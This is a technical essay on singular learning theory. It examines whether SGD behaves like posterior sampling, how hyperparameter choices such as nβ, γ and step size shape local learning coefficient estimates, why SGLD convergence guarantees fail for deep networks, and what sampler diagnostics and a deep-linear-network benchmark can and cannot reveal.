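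The derivation assumes large batches, a learning coefficient that is constant over the region, a steady state, and noise that a single number can describe. The result depends mostly on the last assumption, because any constant, single-number D gives the same exponential form, whether or not it depends on λ, as the paper notes. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that the approximation is reasonable late in training when batches are large. But in the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, larger batches would reduce the noise in both directions by the same factor, so the mismatch would remain.

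Their measurements also raise doubts about the steady state. The distance grew as the 0.33 power of training time for a language model with a million weights, but only as the 0.004 power for ResNet-18, an image classifier. At that rate, training ten times as long would carry the weights only about 1% further. A network that moves this slowly is unlikely to explore the region around it in any realistic time. The power laws fitted the data very well, but the researchers calculated dₛ from the slope of each fit, so a good fit doesn't confirm that λ has the role the theory gives it.

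*Almost Bayesian* fitted the length scale ξ at 0.5 in its comparison with SGLD. The formula makes diffusion faster where λ is low only if ξ is greater than 1. At 0.5, it makes diffusion faster where λ is high, which is the opposite of how the paper interprets it. The close match in the experiment is therefore not clear support for the proposed link between degeneracy and access. The published abstract is fairly careful and limits the claim to "vanilla SGD" and to a local steady state "if it exists".

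### Stages of training and Bayesian transitions

A looser version of the SGD-as-sampler claim concerns the order in which a network acquires its abilities. The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy, which is roughly nL + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ is the learning coefficient. With few examples, the posterior can favour a simple solution with a low λ despite its higher loss. As n grows, the loss term outweighs the λ term, and the posterior moves to the more accurate solution. If the losses of two solutions differ by 0.01 and their learning coefficients by 20, the switch happens at about 20,000 examples. Researchers call this a Bayesian transition, to distinguish it from a dynamical transition, which is a change of solution during a single training run.

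SGD and posterior sampling often seem to correspond. A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues found that small autoencoders change how they encode data during training in a way consistent with Bayesian inference. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) cite this study in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* and looked for the same correspondence in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights.

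Each training sequence consisted of 16 input-output pairs, with noisy outputs produced by a linear rule drawn from a fixed set of M. Each rule had eight coefficients, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. A network can solve this task by ridge regression, a standard method for estimating a linear rule, or by memorising the M rules and weighting them by how well each fits the sequence so far. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution but fails on new rules, while ridge regression also works on new rules.

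For intermediate values of M, the networks first approached ridge regression and later changed to the memorised rules. Their loss on new rules fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts over training, and report that estimates of the local learning coefficient support this explanation.

The explanation is attractive because it accounts for both the appearance of the general solution and its disappearance. But it treats the number of training steps as if it were the number of examples n, and nothing in the theory of the posterior justifies this. A posterior can move to a distant region as soon as the free energies cross, while SGD needs a path that its steps can follow. Other explanations can also produce a similar order. For example, Carroll and colleagues cite a model of a related task in which the network learns from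 context faster than it memorises, and regularising the mechanism for learning from context can later make memorisation take over. The Bayesian account would be easier to distinguish from its rivals if researchers could use it to predict the step at which the change occurs from values of L and λ measured beforehand.

### Adam, learning-rate decay and early stopping

Most of this theory describes plain SGD run indefinitely at a constant learning rate, but developers typically use Adam, reduce the learning rate during training, and stop when the budget runs out.

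Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of that weight's recent mean squared gradient. Near a minimum the gradient is mostly noise, so its mean square is roughly c and the effective learning rate is proportional to 1/√c. If we put this into the formula for v and take c proportional to h, the variance is proportional to 1/√h. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the variances differ by a factor of 10. This is closer to the posterior's factor of 100 than plain SGD gets, but exact agreement would require dividing by c instead of its square root. The calculation also assumes that the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. When they don't, Adam can't rescale them separately.

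Adam might also stick less in degenerate valleys, because it enlarges its steps wherever gradients have been small. This is a guess, since Corlouer and Macé tested only SGD with and without momentum. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that their theory does not fully cover adaptive optimisers, which may have several spectral dimensions during training.

Learning-rate decay undermines the SGD-as-sampler claim more directly. The variance v is proportional to η, so a slow decay to zero removes the jitter and leaves the weights at the minimum. A posterior draw is typically not at the minimum. For a regular model with d weights and n examples, its average excess loss is d/(2n), which is 0.05 for a million weights and ten million examples. After a complete decay, the excess loss would be zero. Decay also stops the slide along valleys, because the slide's speed is proportional to η². But decay helps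 the probe claim, because w* is closer to being a minimum after the jitter has died down.

Even without decay, SGD needs time to reach its stationary distribution. At learning rate η, a displacement in a direction with curvature h takes about 1/(ηh) steps to fade. With η = 0.001, that is 10 steps for a curvature of 100 but a billion steps for a curvature of one millionth. In the small recurrent networks whose curvatures spanned nine orders of magnitude, if a displacement in the steepest direction faded in ten steps, one in the flattest direction would take ten billion.

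*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) describes an argument that stopping training early makes a network effectively more degenerate, because many functions that would eventually differ in loss still have the same loss when training stops. The network therefore has fewer effective dimensions than it would after longer training. The essay adds that this looks very hard to model mathematically for realistic networks. The localised posterior doesn't reproduce the effect by itself, since at a large enough nβ it is sensitive to differences in loss that SGD had no time to act on.

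A trained network has therefore likely settled near the bottom of the loss in steep directions, while its weights in very flat directions still depend mainly on where the run started and on early training. If the learning rate decayed during training, the network is likely closer to the bottom in the steep directions than a posterior draw would be.

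## How the loss, temperature, localisation and coordinates define the neighbourhood

The probe claim holds for any w*, however training reached it, but the researcher has to define the neighbourhood that the samples probe. Six choices define it: the loss, the data, the inverse temperature nβ, the localisation strength γ, the coordinates of the weights, and the set of weights that may move. Changing any of them changes the distribution, and with it the correct answer. The step size, the number of chains and the length of the run only affect how close an estimate comes to that answer. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* acknowledges that β and γ are part of the local posterior's definition, and that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose them.

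In the two-weight network with loss (u + v)², λ depends on both the data and which weights are sampled. It is 1/2 with the original data, which constrain only u + v. Adding the input (1, −1), with the network's current output of 0.6 as the target, keeps w* a minimum but also constrains u − v, so λ rises to 1. With the original data, sampling only u while v is frozen gives 1/2, and so does sampling only v while u is frozen. These add up to 1, twice the value for the whole network. Researchers often sample only some of the weights, such as those in the attention heads, and the results for separate parts don't generally add up to the value for the whole network.

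### What the estimate counts when the loss is quadratic

For a quadratic loss with its minimum at w*, the localised posterior is the Gaussian with covariance matrix (nβH + γI)⁻¹ from the derivation of the Bayesian influence function. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature μᵢ, the displacement from w* therefore has variance 1/(nβμᵢ + γ), which adds ½μᵢ/(nβμᵢ + γ) to the average excess loss. The LLC estimator multiplies the total over all directions by nβ:

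λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

A direction adds almost 1/2 to the estimate if its curvature is far above γ/nβ, almost nothing if it is far below, and exactly 1/4 if it equals γ/nβ. The estimate is therefore about half the number of directions with curvature above γ/nβ.

Suppose a network has three directions with curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0, and nβ is 1,000. The true λ is 1, because two directions are curved.

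| Curvature | Contribution at γ = 1 (cutoff 0.001) | Contribution at γ = 100 (cutoff 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4995 | 0.4545 |
| 0.01 | 0.4545 | 0.0455 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate | 0.954 | 0.500 |

Both columns use the same network and data, and each estimate is exact for its own distribution. At γ = 100, the estimate happens to equal the λ of a network with only one constrained direction.

The curvature cutoff affects how to read published LLC values. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of around 1,000 for a network with 1.86 million weights, trained on handwritten digits, and emphasised how much smaller this is than the number of weights. They used 60,000 examples and γ = 100, which puts the cutoff at about 0.018. If the loss were quadratic, their estimate would mean that roughly 2,000 directions have curvature above 0.018. With a smaller γ, the estimate would include more directions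 if many curvatures lie just below the cutoff.

For a quadratic loss, the estimate depends only on the ratio γ/nβ, so raising nβ tenfold has the same effect as dividing γ by ten. Much the same is true of the leading term of the Bayesian influence function, which can be written as

BIF ≈ −(1/nβ) ∇Aᵀ (H + (γ/nβ) I)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here nβ on its own sets only the overall scale, and the ratio determines how the training examples rank. If the ratio is far above every curvature, H becomes negligible and the formula reduces to −∇A·∇ℓᵢ/γ. This is an inner product of two gradients at w*, which a researcher could compute without sampling.

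When the loss is not quadratic, the size of γ also matters by itself, because it determines how far the samples travel along flat directions. In the valley with loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², SGD slid towards the origin but slowed down before reaching it. Suppose training stopped at (0, 0.5), where λ is 1/2, compared with 1/3 at the origin. With γ = 1, the Gaussian barely penalises the origin, and the estimate approaches 1/3 as nβ grows. With γ = 1,000, the samples stay near (0, 0.5), and the estimate is about 1/2 when nβ is large. The free-energy formula that Lau and colleagues use depends on the assumption that w* is at least as degenerate as every minimum near it, which excludes such cases.

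### The settings that researchers have used

The table gives the settings for six experiments. The nβ values for Lau and colleagues follow from their rule that β = 1/log n. The last column is the standard deviation of the samples in an exactly flat direction.

| Experiment | nβ | γ | γ/nβ | 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, larger deep linear networks | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 | 1 |
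| Lau and colleagues, handwritten digits | 5,500 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| *Bayesian Influence Functions*, ImageNet classifier | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |
| *Bayesian Influence Functions*, Pythia-2.8B | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 0.012 |
| *Bayesian Influence Functions*, fine-tuned Pythia-14M | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | 0.0045 |
| *Patterning in Practice*, Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 50,000 | 167 | 0.0045 |

The cutoffs span seven orders of magnitude, but they aren't directly comparable because each has to be judged against the curvatures of its own network. Still, the largest curvature in the small Shakespeare model was about 217, so an LLC estimate would count very little there with a cutoff of 167. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the chains, and warn that a large γ can overwhelm the signal from the loss. Later work on larger models uses values thousands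 of times higher. A strong pull is useful because under a weak one the samples may be networks that no longer behave like w*, but if the pull is too strong, the samples describe little except the Gaussian.

Papers differ in how they justify β as well as in the value they choose. Lau and colleagues take β from Watanabe's theorem but don't always follow it strictly. For a language model trained on about 5 million sequences, they set β to 1/log 100, where 100 was the training batch size. This is over three times the value they would have got by using the number of sequences instead.

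*Bayesian Influence Functions* treats nβ as a single number to tune, for two reasons. The first is that temperature determines how fine a structure in the loss landscape the samples can reveal. The second is that a network trained by repeated small steps may not have learned as much from its data as a Bayesian learner with n examples would. Both are reasonable grounds for departing from β = 1/log n, but neither determines which value to use instead.

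For the Gemma reward model in *Patterning in Practice*, the 1/log n rule would give an nβ of about 6,600, which is 22 times the 300 used. The paper cites a proof that its susceptibility estimator converges to the right value as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero, but the proof does not establish that 300 is large enough for a model with nine billion weights.

Some settings are chosen to keep the sampler stable. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, used values of γ from 1 to 5 and tuned the sampler for numerical stability. A stable chain is necessary, but stability is no reason to think that one neighbourhood is more informative about the network than another.

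How much the choice of settings matters seems to vary by task. *Bayesian Influence Functions* reports a sweep for a small image classifier, with nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000. The influence scores predicted the results of retraining about equally well throughout, provided that the chain's loss had levelled off. For the fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the quality of the predictions depended on the settings, and the paper reports the best result from a wide search. The stability in the image experiment is encouraging, but it may have arisen because most curvatures were below 0.33, the lowest cutoff in the sweep. In that case, every setting would have produced nearly the same ranking as the plain inner product of gradients.

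### Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network

The Gaussian around w* has the same width for every weight, so the neighbourhood it defines depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the network's function unchanged, but changes how far its weights are from weights that compute other functions.

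Suppose a one-unit network outputs b·max(0, ax), and the input and target are always 1. For positive a, the squared error is (ab − 1)². The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and both have zero loss. Random noise with standard deviation σ in both weights changes the output by about 1.4σ at the first setting and 10σ at the second. The curvature of the loss across the zero-loss curve ab = 1 is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. With γ/(nβ) at 4 and nβ large, the LLC estimates are 0.25 and 0.49.

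The true λ is 1/2 at both settings. Lau and colleagues prove that λ is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Near w*, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can alter the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. They note that the proof works only in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, since the volume at any fixed tolerance does change. Estimates at a finite temperature are invariant only to the extent that γ is too weak to affect them.

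Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested whether the estimates change when two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network are rescaled by a factor α, which they varied over eight orders of magnitude. The estimates stayed the same, within statistical error. But they had to give each weight its own step size, which they set by hand from the known value of α. In practice nobody knows the right scales in advance, so the sampler would have to learn them. Changing the step sizes also doesn't change the target distribution, if the noise is adjusted to match. The localisation term, with strength γ, therefore still pulls equally on all the rescaled weights, and would break the invariance if γ were large enough.

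One could instead measure each weight's displacement relative to its trained value. This would cancel the rescaling but freeze any weight whose trained value is zero.

The scale of the weights also complicates comparisons between networks. When Lau and colleagues compared learning rates and batch sizes, they used the sampler settings from one calibration run for every network. This is sensible, but the same γ allows larger changes in a network's function if its weights are at a scale where the function is more sensitive to them. If the learning rate affects that scale, some of the difference in estimates could come from scale rather than λ.

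### Checkpoints that are not minima of the chosen loss

The quadratic formula assumed that w* is a minimum. This assumption can fail when researchers sample with a different loss from the one used in training. In one experiment, Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty on large weights but left the penalty out when they sampled. Training with a penalty settles where the slope of the penalty cancels the slope of the original loss, so the original loss still slopes at w*.

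Suppose the loss has slope g in a direction with no curvature. The samples then shift downhill by nβg/γ on average, which changes the LLC estimate by

−(nβg)²/γ

With nβ at 5,000, a slope of only 0.001 lowers the estimate by 0.25 at γ = 100 and by 25 at γ = 1. A slope also lowers the estimate in a direction that curves upwards, but by less.

Downward curvature lowers the learning coefficient estimate too. With nβ at 5,000 and γ at 100, a direction with curvature −0.01 contributes −0.5, which cancels the contribution of one steep direction. If γ is below 50, the Gaussian is too weak to keep the samples near w* in that direction, and only the higher-order terms of the loss can stop them from moving away.

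An LLC can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a clear sign of a problem. A positive estimate doesn't guarantee that w* is a minimum, though. If the steep directions contribute 1,000 and slopes elsewhere subtract 300, the result is 700, which looks normal. Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand, and report that these were too rare to change their curves, but this catches only the obvious failures. They also found that a stronger penalty on the weights was associated with a lower LLC. This result is weaker evidence of simplicity than it appears, because a stronger penalty can leave a steeper slope in the sampled loss, which would lower the estimate even if the curvatures were the same.

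When an estimate is negative, Lau and colleagues suggest using smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ. Smaller steps or shorter chains may leave the neighbourhood underexplored, and a larger γ may make the localisation term outweigh the loss.

The divergence from the trained network's own predictions, which Ji and colleagues use in place of the loss, gets rid of the problem at its source, because its minimum is at w* by construction:

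K(w) = average over inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x, w*) log [p(y | x, w*) / p(y | x, w)]

The Hessian of K at w* is the Fisher information, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the quadratic formula gives an estimate between 0 and half the number of weights. The network's own predictions now serve as the true distribution, so w* reproduces that distribution exactly and Watanabe's condition on the log-probability gaps holds automatically.

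The drawback is that a network that has learned a false rule gets the same value as it would if the rule were true. The value describes how far the weights can move before the predictions change, which may well be what someone studying a deployed network wants to know. But a susceptibility computed with K describes a learner whose data the network has labelled, so it no longer predicts the response to a change in the original training data.

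### Finite temperature and the singular limit

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that measurements of this kind do not really measure singularities. Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's mathematics, which gives the right answer for a fixed network and data distribution once the number of examples, n, is large enough. But a network with many weights could, in the worst case, need exponentially many examples. The theory also needs the singularity to be exact. If a small imperfection in the data or architecture slightly curves the flat directions, the limit is that of a regular model, except for directions that stay flat because of symmetries in the architecture.

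A model with one weight w and loss w⁴ + 0.001w² shows how the estimate of λ depends on temperature. The second derivative at zero is positive, so λ is 1/2. Without localisation, a perfect sampler would give about 0.255 at nβ = 1,000, close to the 1/4 of a pure quartic. The estimate reaches 0.50 only at a much larger nβ, such as ten billion. At ordinary temperatures the samples lie too far from the minimum for the quadratic term to have much effect on the estimate. The value of 0.255 correctly describes the loss at that scale, and is arguably more useful than λ.

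Lakkapragada's experiments seem to include a real case of this. Polynomials with adjustable coefficients are regular models, so λ should be about half the degree, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from the narrowest interval. The quadratic formula can explain this. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the tenth power of x is at most 0.001, so the loss has a curvature of only about 10⁻⁷ along its coefficient. With 500 examples, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, the cutoff would be about 0.012, so the estimator would miss this direction and many others, although none of them is exactly flat. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs makes different coefficients give the same function, but that can't be the reason, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

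Vaintrob gives two examples of larger systems. In the first, a network learns two matrices whose product should equal a target matrix. The theory works well if some of the target's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, however, the singular values of weight matrices tend to decline roughly as a power law, with no gap between large and small. According to Vaintrob, treating the small ones as zero then gives the wrong growth law for the free energy, though the essay omits most of the calculation. The second example is modular addition trained with squared error, where another theory predicts the free energy well by treating each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution. The leading coefficient of the free energy is not a rational number, as a learning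 coefficient would have to be.

Vaintrob's essay praises the experiments on susceptibilities and attention heads but proposes interpreting their results in the language of physics. The LLC estimate would be a heat capacity, which measures how average energy responds to temperature. Every system with an energy and a temperature has one, singular or not. This interpretation seems right for the large models in the table above. It also means that Watanabe's theorem lends little support to the measurements on those models, so their reliability has to be established by experiment.

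Lau and colleagues argue that, for their image classifiers, absolute values matter less than changes and rankings, and they compare only networks that differ in a single training setting. Lakkapragada's results for low-rank matrix factorisation support this view. The theoretical LLC for rank r is −0.5r² + 100r, and the fitted curve had coefficients of −0.429 and 87.3. The estimates were therefore about 13% too low, but they rose with rank as predicted.

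However, the choice of cutoff can change which of two networks appears more complex. Suppose network A has one direction with curvature 100, network B has three with curvature 0.01, and all their other directions are flat. At a cutoff of 0.001, the estimates are 0.50 for A and 1.36 for B, so B appears more complex. At a cutoff of 1, they are 0.50 and 0.015, so A does. A ranking that persists over a wide range of the cutoff γ/nβ is good evidence of a real difference between the networks, but one that appears at only a single setting may be due only to the choice of cutoff.

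## Whether the sampler reaches the distribution it is meant to sample

A researcher's settings define a target distribution, but the chain may fail to sample it. The step size, batch size and run length affect both which networks the chain visits and how precise the estimates are. No existing theorem bounds the resulting error for deep networks.

### Why the convergence guarantees do not apply

SGLD approximates the Langevin diffusion, a continuous random process in which the weights drift downhill while Brownian motion perturbs them. The localised posterior is the stationary distribution of this diffusion, so weights that start with that distribution keep it. Larsson notes that the diffusion never reaches infinity in finite time when the loss is nonnegative and analytic. But a computer has to simulate it in steps of finite length, treating the gradient as constant during each step.

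This is safe if the gradient changes slowly. Proofs that SGLD converges therefore usually require a Lipschitz gradient, meaning that the gradients at any two weight settings differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the settings. Such a gradient can grow no faster than linearly. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) also requires the negative log of the target density to curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Under these conditions, and some on the batch noise, it proves that the distance between SGLD's long-run distribution and the target is at most proportional to the step size. The two-weight network with loss (u + v)² meets these conditions. At nβ = 5,000 and γ = 100, the negative log density has a curvature of 20,100 across the valley and 100 along it.

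Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks do not meet this condition. The output of an N-layer network is a product of N matrices, so it has degree N in the weights and the squared error has degree 2N. The gradient has degree 2N − 1, which is linear only when N = 1, and a one-layer network has no degenerate minima. Localisation doesn't help, because it adds only a linear term to the gradient. ReLU networks have a similar problem, since doubling every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by 1,024.

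The loss w⁴ is enough to show what goes wrong. Take nβ = 1,000, a negligible γ and a step size ε of 0.01. Without its noise, one SGLD step is

w → w − (ε/2) nβ · 4w³ = w (1 − 20w²)

If |w| is below about 0.32, the step brings the weight closer to zero. Above that, the step overshoots zero and lands farther from it on the other side. From 0.35, the next positions are −0.51, 2.1, −185 and then more than 100 million. The noise in each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a chain will usually cross the threshold within a few hundred steps, even though the target distribution has almost no probability beyond it.

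With ε = 0.001, the threshold moves out to 1, which is 32 standard deviations of a single step's noise, and no chain of practical length will reach it. But no fixed step size removes the threshold. *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* (Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, 2009) proves that for a large class of processes whose coefficients grow faster than linearly, the expected squared error of this kind of simulation goes to infinity as the steps shrink. Blow-ups become exponentially rare, but they are so large that they dominate the expectation.

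A researcher who runs a few chains will probably never see such a blow-up. *Convergence of the stochastic Euler scheme for locally Lipschitz coefficients* (2009) uses the rarity of blow-ups to prove that averages over simulated runs of a fixed duration can still converge. This is probably part of why SGLD works as well as it does. For SGLD, though, the theorem requires a limit on how sharply the loss curves downwards anywhere. The loss w⁴ meets this condition, but u²v² does not, because at points where u = v it has a direction with curvature −2u², which has no lower bound. Deep linear networks contain many such products, so even this weaker guarantee does not cover them.

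### Errors from the step size and from random batches

When the loss is quadratic, the effect of the step size can be calculated. Consider a direction in which the loss has curvature μ, and write a for nβμ + γ. A displacement x from w* changes at each step according to

x → (1 − εa/2) x + √ε ξ

and in the long run its variance settles at

1 / (a (1 − εa/4))

A finite step always gives the samples a variance above the correct value of 1/a, and the chain becomes unstable at ε = 4/a. But the spread starts from zero at w* and takes about 1/(εa) steps to build up, so a chain with very small steps may stop before it has spread far enough.

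Both errors appear in the earlier example with curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0, at nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1. The table gives the expected LLC estimate from the loss at step 1,000.

| Step size ε | From curvature 1 | From curvature 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 0.505 | 0.162 | 0.67 |
| 0.0004 | 0.555 | 0.449 | 1.00 |
| 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.457 | 1.46 |
| Perfect sampler | 0.4995 | 0.4545 | 0.954 |

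Furman and Lau report the same pattern from experience, with underestimates when steps are too small and overestimates when they are too large. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that a fixed step size will leave some bias however long the chain runs.

Random batches add another error. If c is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next and b is the batch size, the ratio of batch noise to deliberate noise, measured by variance, is

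ε (nβ)² c / (4b)

Researchers often sample the ordinary posterior, where β = 1, with a step size proportional to 1/n. The ratio of batch noise variance to injected noise variance is then proportional to n, so with enough data almost all the noise comes from the batches. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse and Moulines, 2018) showed that in this case SGLD settles far from the posterior and behaves like SGD. For 60,000 examples, tempering the posterior by setting β to 1/log n makes the ratio about 120 times smaller at the same step size.

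Brosse and Moulines recommend reducing the noise with control variates. Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019) explain in *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo* that the sampler computes the exact gradient once, at a reference point, and then uses batches only to estimate how the current gradient differs from the one at the reference point. The error is zero at the reference point and grows with distance from it. The method seems well suited to sampling near w*, although none of the five samplers that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested uses it.

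Another remedy is to shrink the steps during the run, as Welling and Teh originally proposed. *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) describes a proof that averages then converge, under conditions that deep linear networks also violate. Even when the averages converge, the error after K steps falls at best like K^(−1/3), so halving it takes at least eight times as many steps.

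Batches can also distort the measurement itself. To save computation, Lau and colleagues reuse the batch loss from each SGLD step instead of computing the loss on all the data. The resulting errors tend to cancel in an average, but they inflate a variance. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, estimated the LLC from (nβ)² times the variance of the loss, in five training runs of a small digit classifier. Cai evaluated each sampled network on several batches to estimate the noise and subtract it. At epoch 40, noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected value. The uncorrected value fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run, whereas the corrected one reached a low in mid-training and then rose. A covariance between two losses would have the same problem if both were computed on the same random batch.

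### What the usual checks can detect

The simplest check is the loss trace, a plot of the loss at each step. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the trace stops rising and discarding the steps before that. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. This check would catch the problem at the smallest step size in the table, where the loss is still climbing at step 1,000. At the largest step size, however, the trace would be flat and the estimate would still be 53% too high.

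Another warning sign is an impossible estimate, either negative or above half the number of weights. The upper limit is rarely much use. In the table it is 1.5, so 1.46 passes. The digit classifier has 1.86 million weights and an estimated LLC of around 1,000, so the estimate could be 900 times too high without exceeding the limit. Cai's calculations suggest a better test when w* is not a minimum. In a flat direction, a slope raises the variance-based estimate by as much as it lowers the usual one, so a large gap between the two would be evidence of a slope that cannot be seen from the usual estimate alone.

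Acceptance rates test the step size more directly. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) proposes a Langevin step and then accepts or rejects it with a probability that exactly corrects the error of taking a finite step. Lau and colleagues suggest calculating this probability on a fraction of the steps, without rejecting any, and choosing a step size for which it averages 0.9 to 0.95. At the largest step size in the table, the average would be about 0.82, so this check catches an error that the trace and the limits miss. (Their guide says to increase the step size when acceptance is too low, which must be a slip because larger steps lower it further.) But tiny steps would nearly always be accepted, so a high rate doesn't show that the chain has travelled far enough.

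With several chains, a researcher can also check whether they agree. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let V be an estimate of the total variance that also includes differences between the chains' means. The standard statistic is

R̂ = √(V/W)

which is close to 1 when the chains agree. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) recommends using samples only if R̂ is below 1.01. For long chains, this means that the variance between the chains' means is at most about 2% of the variance within them.

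A low R̂ is not enough if the samples are highly correlated. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chains:

effective sample size = number of draws / (1 + 2 Σₖ ρₖ)

where ρₖ is the correlation between draws k steps apart. *A practical guide to pseudo-marginal methods for computational inference in systems biology* (2019) cites a recommended minimum of 400. That can be expensive. Under plain SGLD with the settings that *Patterning in Practice* lists for Gemma 2 9B, successive displacements in a flat direction would have a correlation of 0.9975. Each effective draw would then take about 800 steps, and 400 draws would take 320,000.

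Both statistics describe how well the chains sample their own long-run distribution, which may differ from the target. Nemeth and Fearnhead therefore consider the standard diagnostics unsuitable for tuning samplers that use random batches. In the example above, larger steps make successive draws less correlated, so the effective sample size is highest at the step size that gives the worst estimate. Nemeth and Fearnhead recommend the kernel Stein discrepancy instead, which uses the gradient of the target's log density to test whether the samples fit the target.

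### A benchmark with known answers

Neither theory nor these checks can establish whether a sampler reaches its target distribution, so Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks, using constructed solutions whose exact LLCs they could calculate. Earlier tests by Lau and colleagues and by Furman and Lau compared each estimate with the lowest LLC among all the network's perfect solutions, which is only a lower bound on the LLC of the solution being sampled.

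They used two kinds of solution. "Special" points are the most degenerate solutions, where many branches of the zero-loss set meet, and a formula gives their LLC even for networks with about 100 million weights. "Generic" points are randomly constructed and usually less degenerate. Finding their LLCs requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 weights.

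The benchmark covers five samplers:

- Plain SGLD.
- SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which, like Adam, divides each weight's step size by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient.
- An Adam-like version, which also averages the gradient itself over recent steps.
- SGHMC, which gives the weights momentum and friction.
- SGNHT, which also adjusts the friction during the run.

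RMSProp preconditioning automates the rescaling that Furman and Lau did by hand on the layers of a ReLU network. It sets step sizes using a running average of squared gradients that includes the current one, so a sudden large gradient immediately shrinks the step. Exact sampling requires an extra correction term when step sizes depend on the weights, and the benchmark's algorithm omits this term.

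Hitchcock and Hoogland ran a single chain of 50,000 steps for each network and kept only the last 5,000. They set γ = 1 and used a million training examples in batches of 500. They measured the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, over 100 networks of each size.

At special points, every sampler had an average error of about zero at some step size. The RMSProp and Adam versions did so over a wider range of step sizes and with less variation between networks. Plain SGLD's average error was near zero only at step sizes where a substantial share of its chains diverged. The two adaptive samplers had a clear advantage in networks with 1 million and 10 million weights, but the advantage was smaller at 100 million and less clear at 100,000.

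On the small networks, where the researchers could compare both kinds of point, the ranking was different:

| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Underestimates | Accurate |
| RMSProp version | Slight overestimates | Consistent overestimates |
| Adam version | Slight overestimates | Consistent overestimates |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate but more variable | Accurate |

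Larger steps did not correct SGLD's underestimates at special points, and made more of its chains fail. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic points. These matter because trained networks may well be closer to generic points than to special ones, and nobody can run this comparison on large networks. The small-network results also favour all the samplers, because the researchers chose each sampler's step size by its accuracy against the known answers.

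They also measured how often a sampler correctly ranks two networks by LLC, because many applications depend only on changes in the LLC. The adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes, especially on larger networks. However, the networks in the 10-million class have between 2 and 20 layers and widths between 500 and 2,000, so their true LLCs can differ enormously. Ranking them is therefore easier than following a single network through training, which requires detecting much smaller differences.

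#### An attention head without a known answer

Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated the LLC of one attention head in a four-layer language model at many points during training, using step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. The RMSProp version gave similar curves across these step sizes, with fewer spikes in the loss trace, while plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves. Some of the SGLD estimates must therefore be wrong. The RMSProp estimates could be wrong too, because the true values are unknown and a consistent overestimate like the one at generic points would be just as stable across step sizes.

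The more useful difference is in how the samplers fail. When the steps are too large, the RMSProp version returns an error value or, in the linear networks, an estimate far above the theoretical maximum. Plain SGLD can return "plausible but inaccurate estimates with no obvious warning sign". The Adam version also deteriorates gradually on the linear networks, with no obvious sign in its loss traces. When a network's true LLC is unknown, the RMSProp version's visible failures are a good reason to prefer it.

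### From linear networks to transformers

In a deep linear network, λ equals half the codimension of the zero-loss set, which is the number of independent directions that lead out of it. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that in general, half the codimension is only an upper limit on λ. The loss w⁴, for example, has a codimension of 1 but a λ of 1/4. The benchmark therefore never tests minima that are flatter than their codimension implies, though transformers may have many of them. One example of such a minimum is the valley where SGD got stuck, whose walls have no curvature.

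The benchmark's starting points are also unusually favourable, because every chain starts at an exact minimum, while a trained transformer may not be at a minimum of the loss that a researcher samples.

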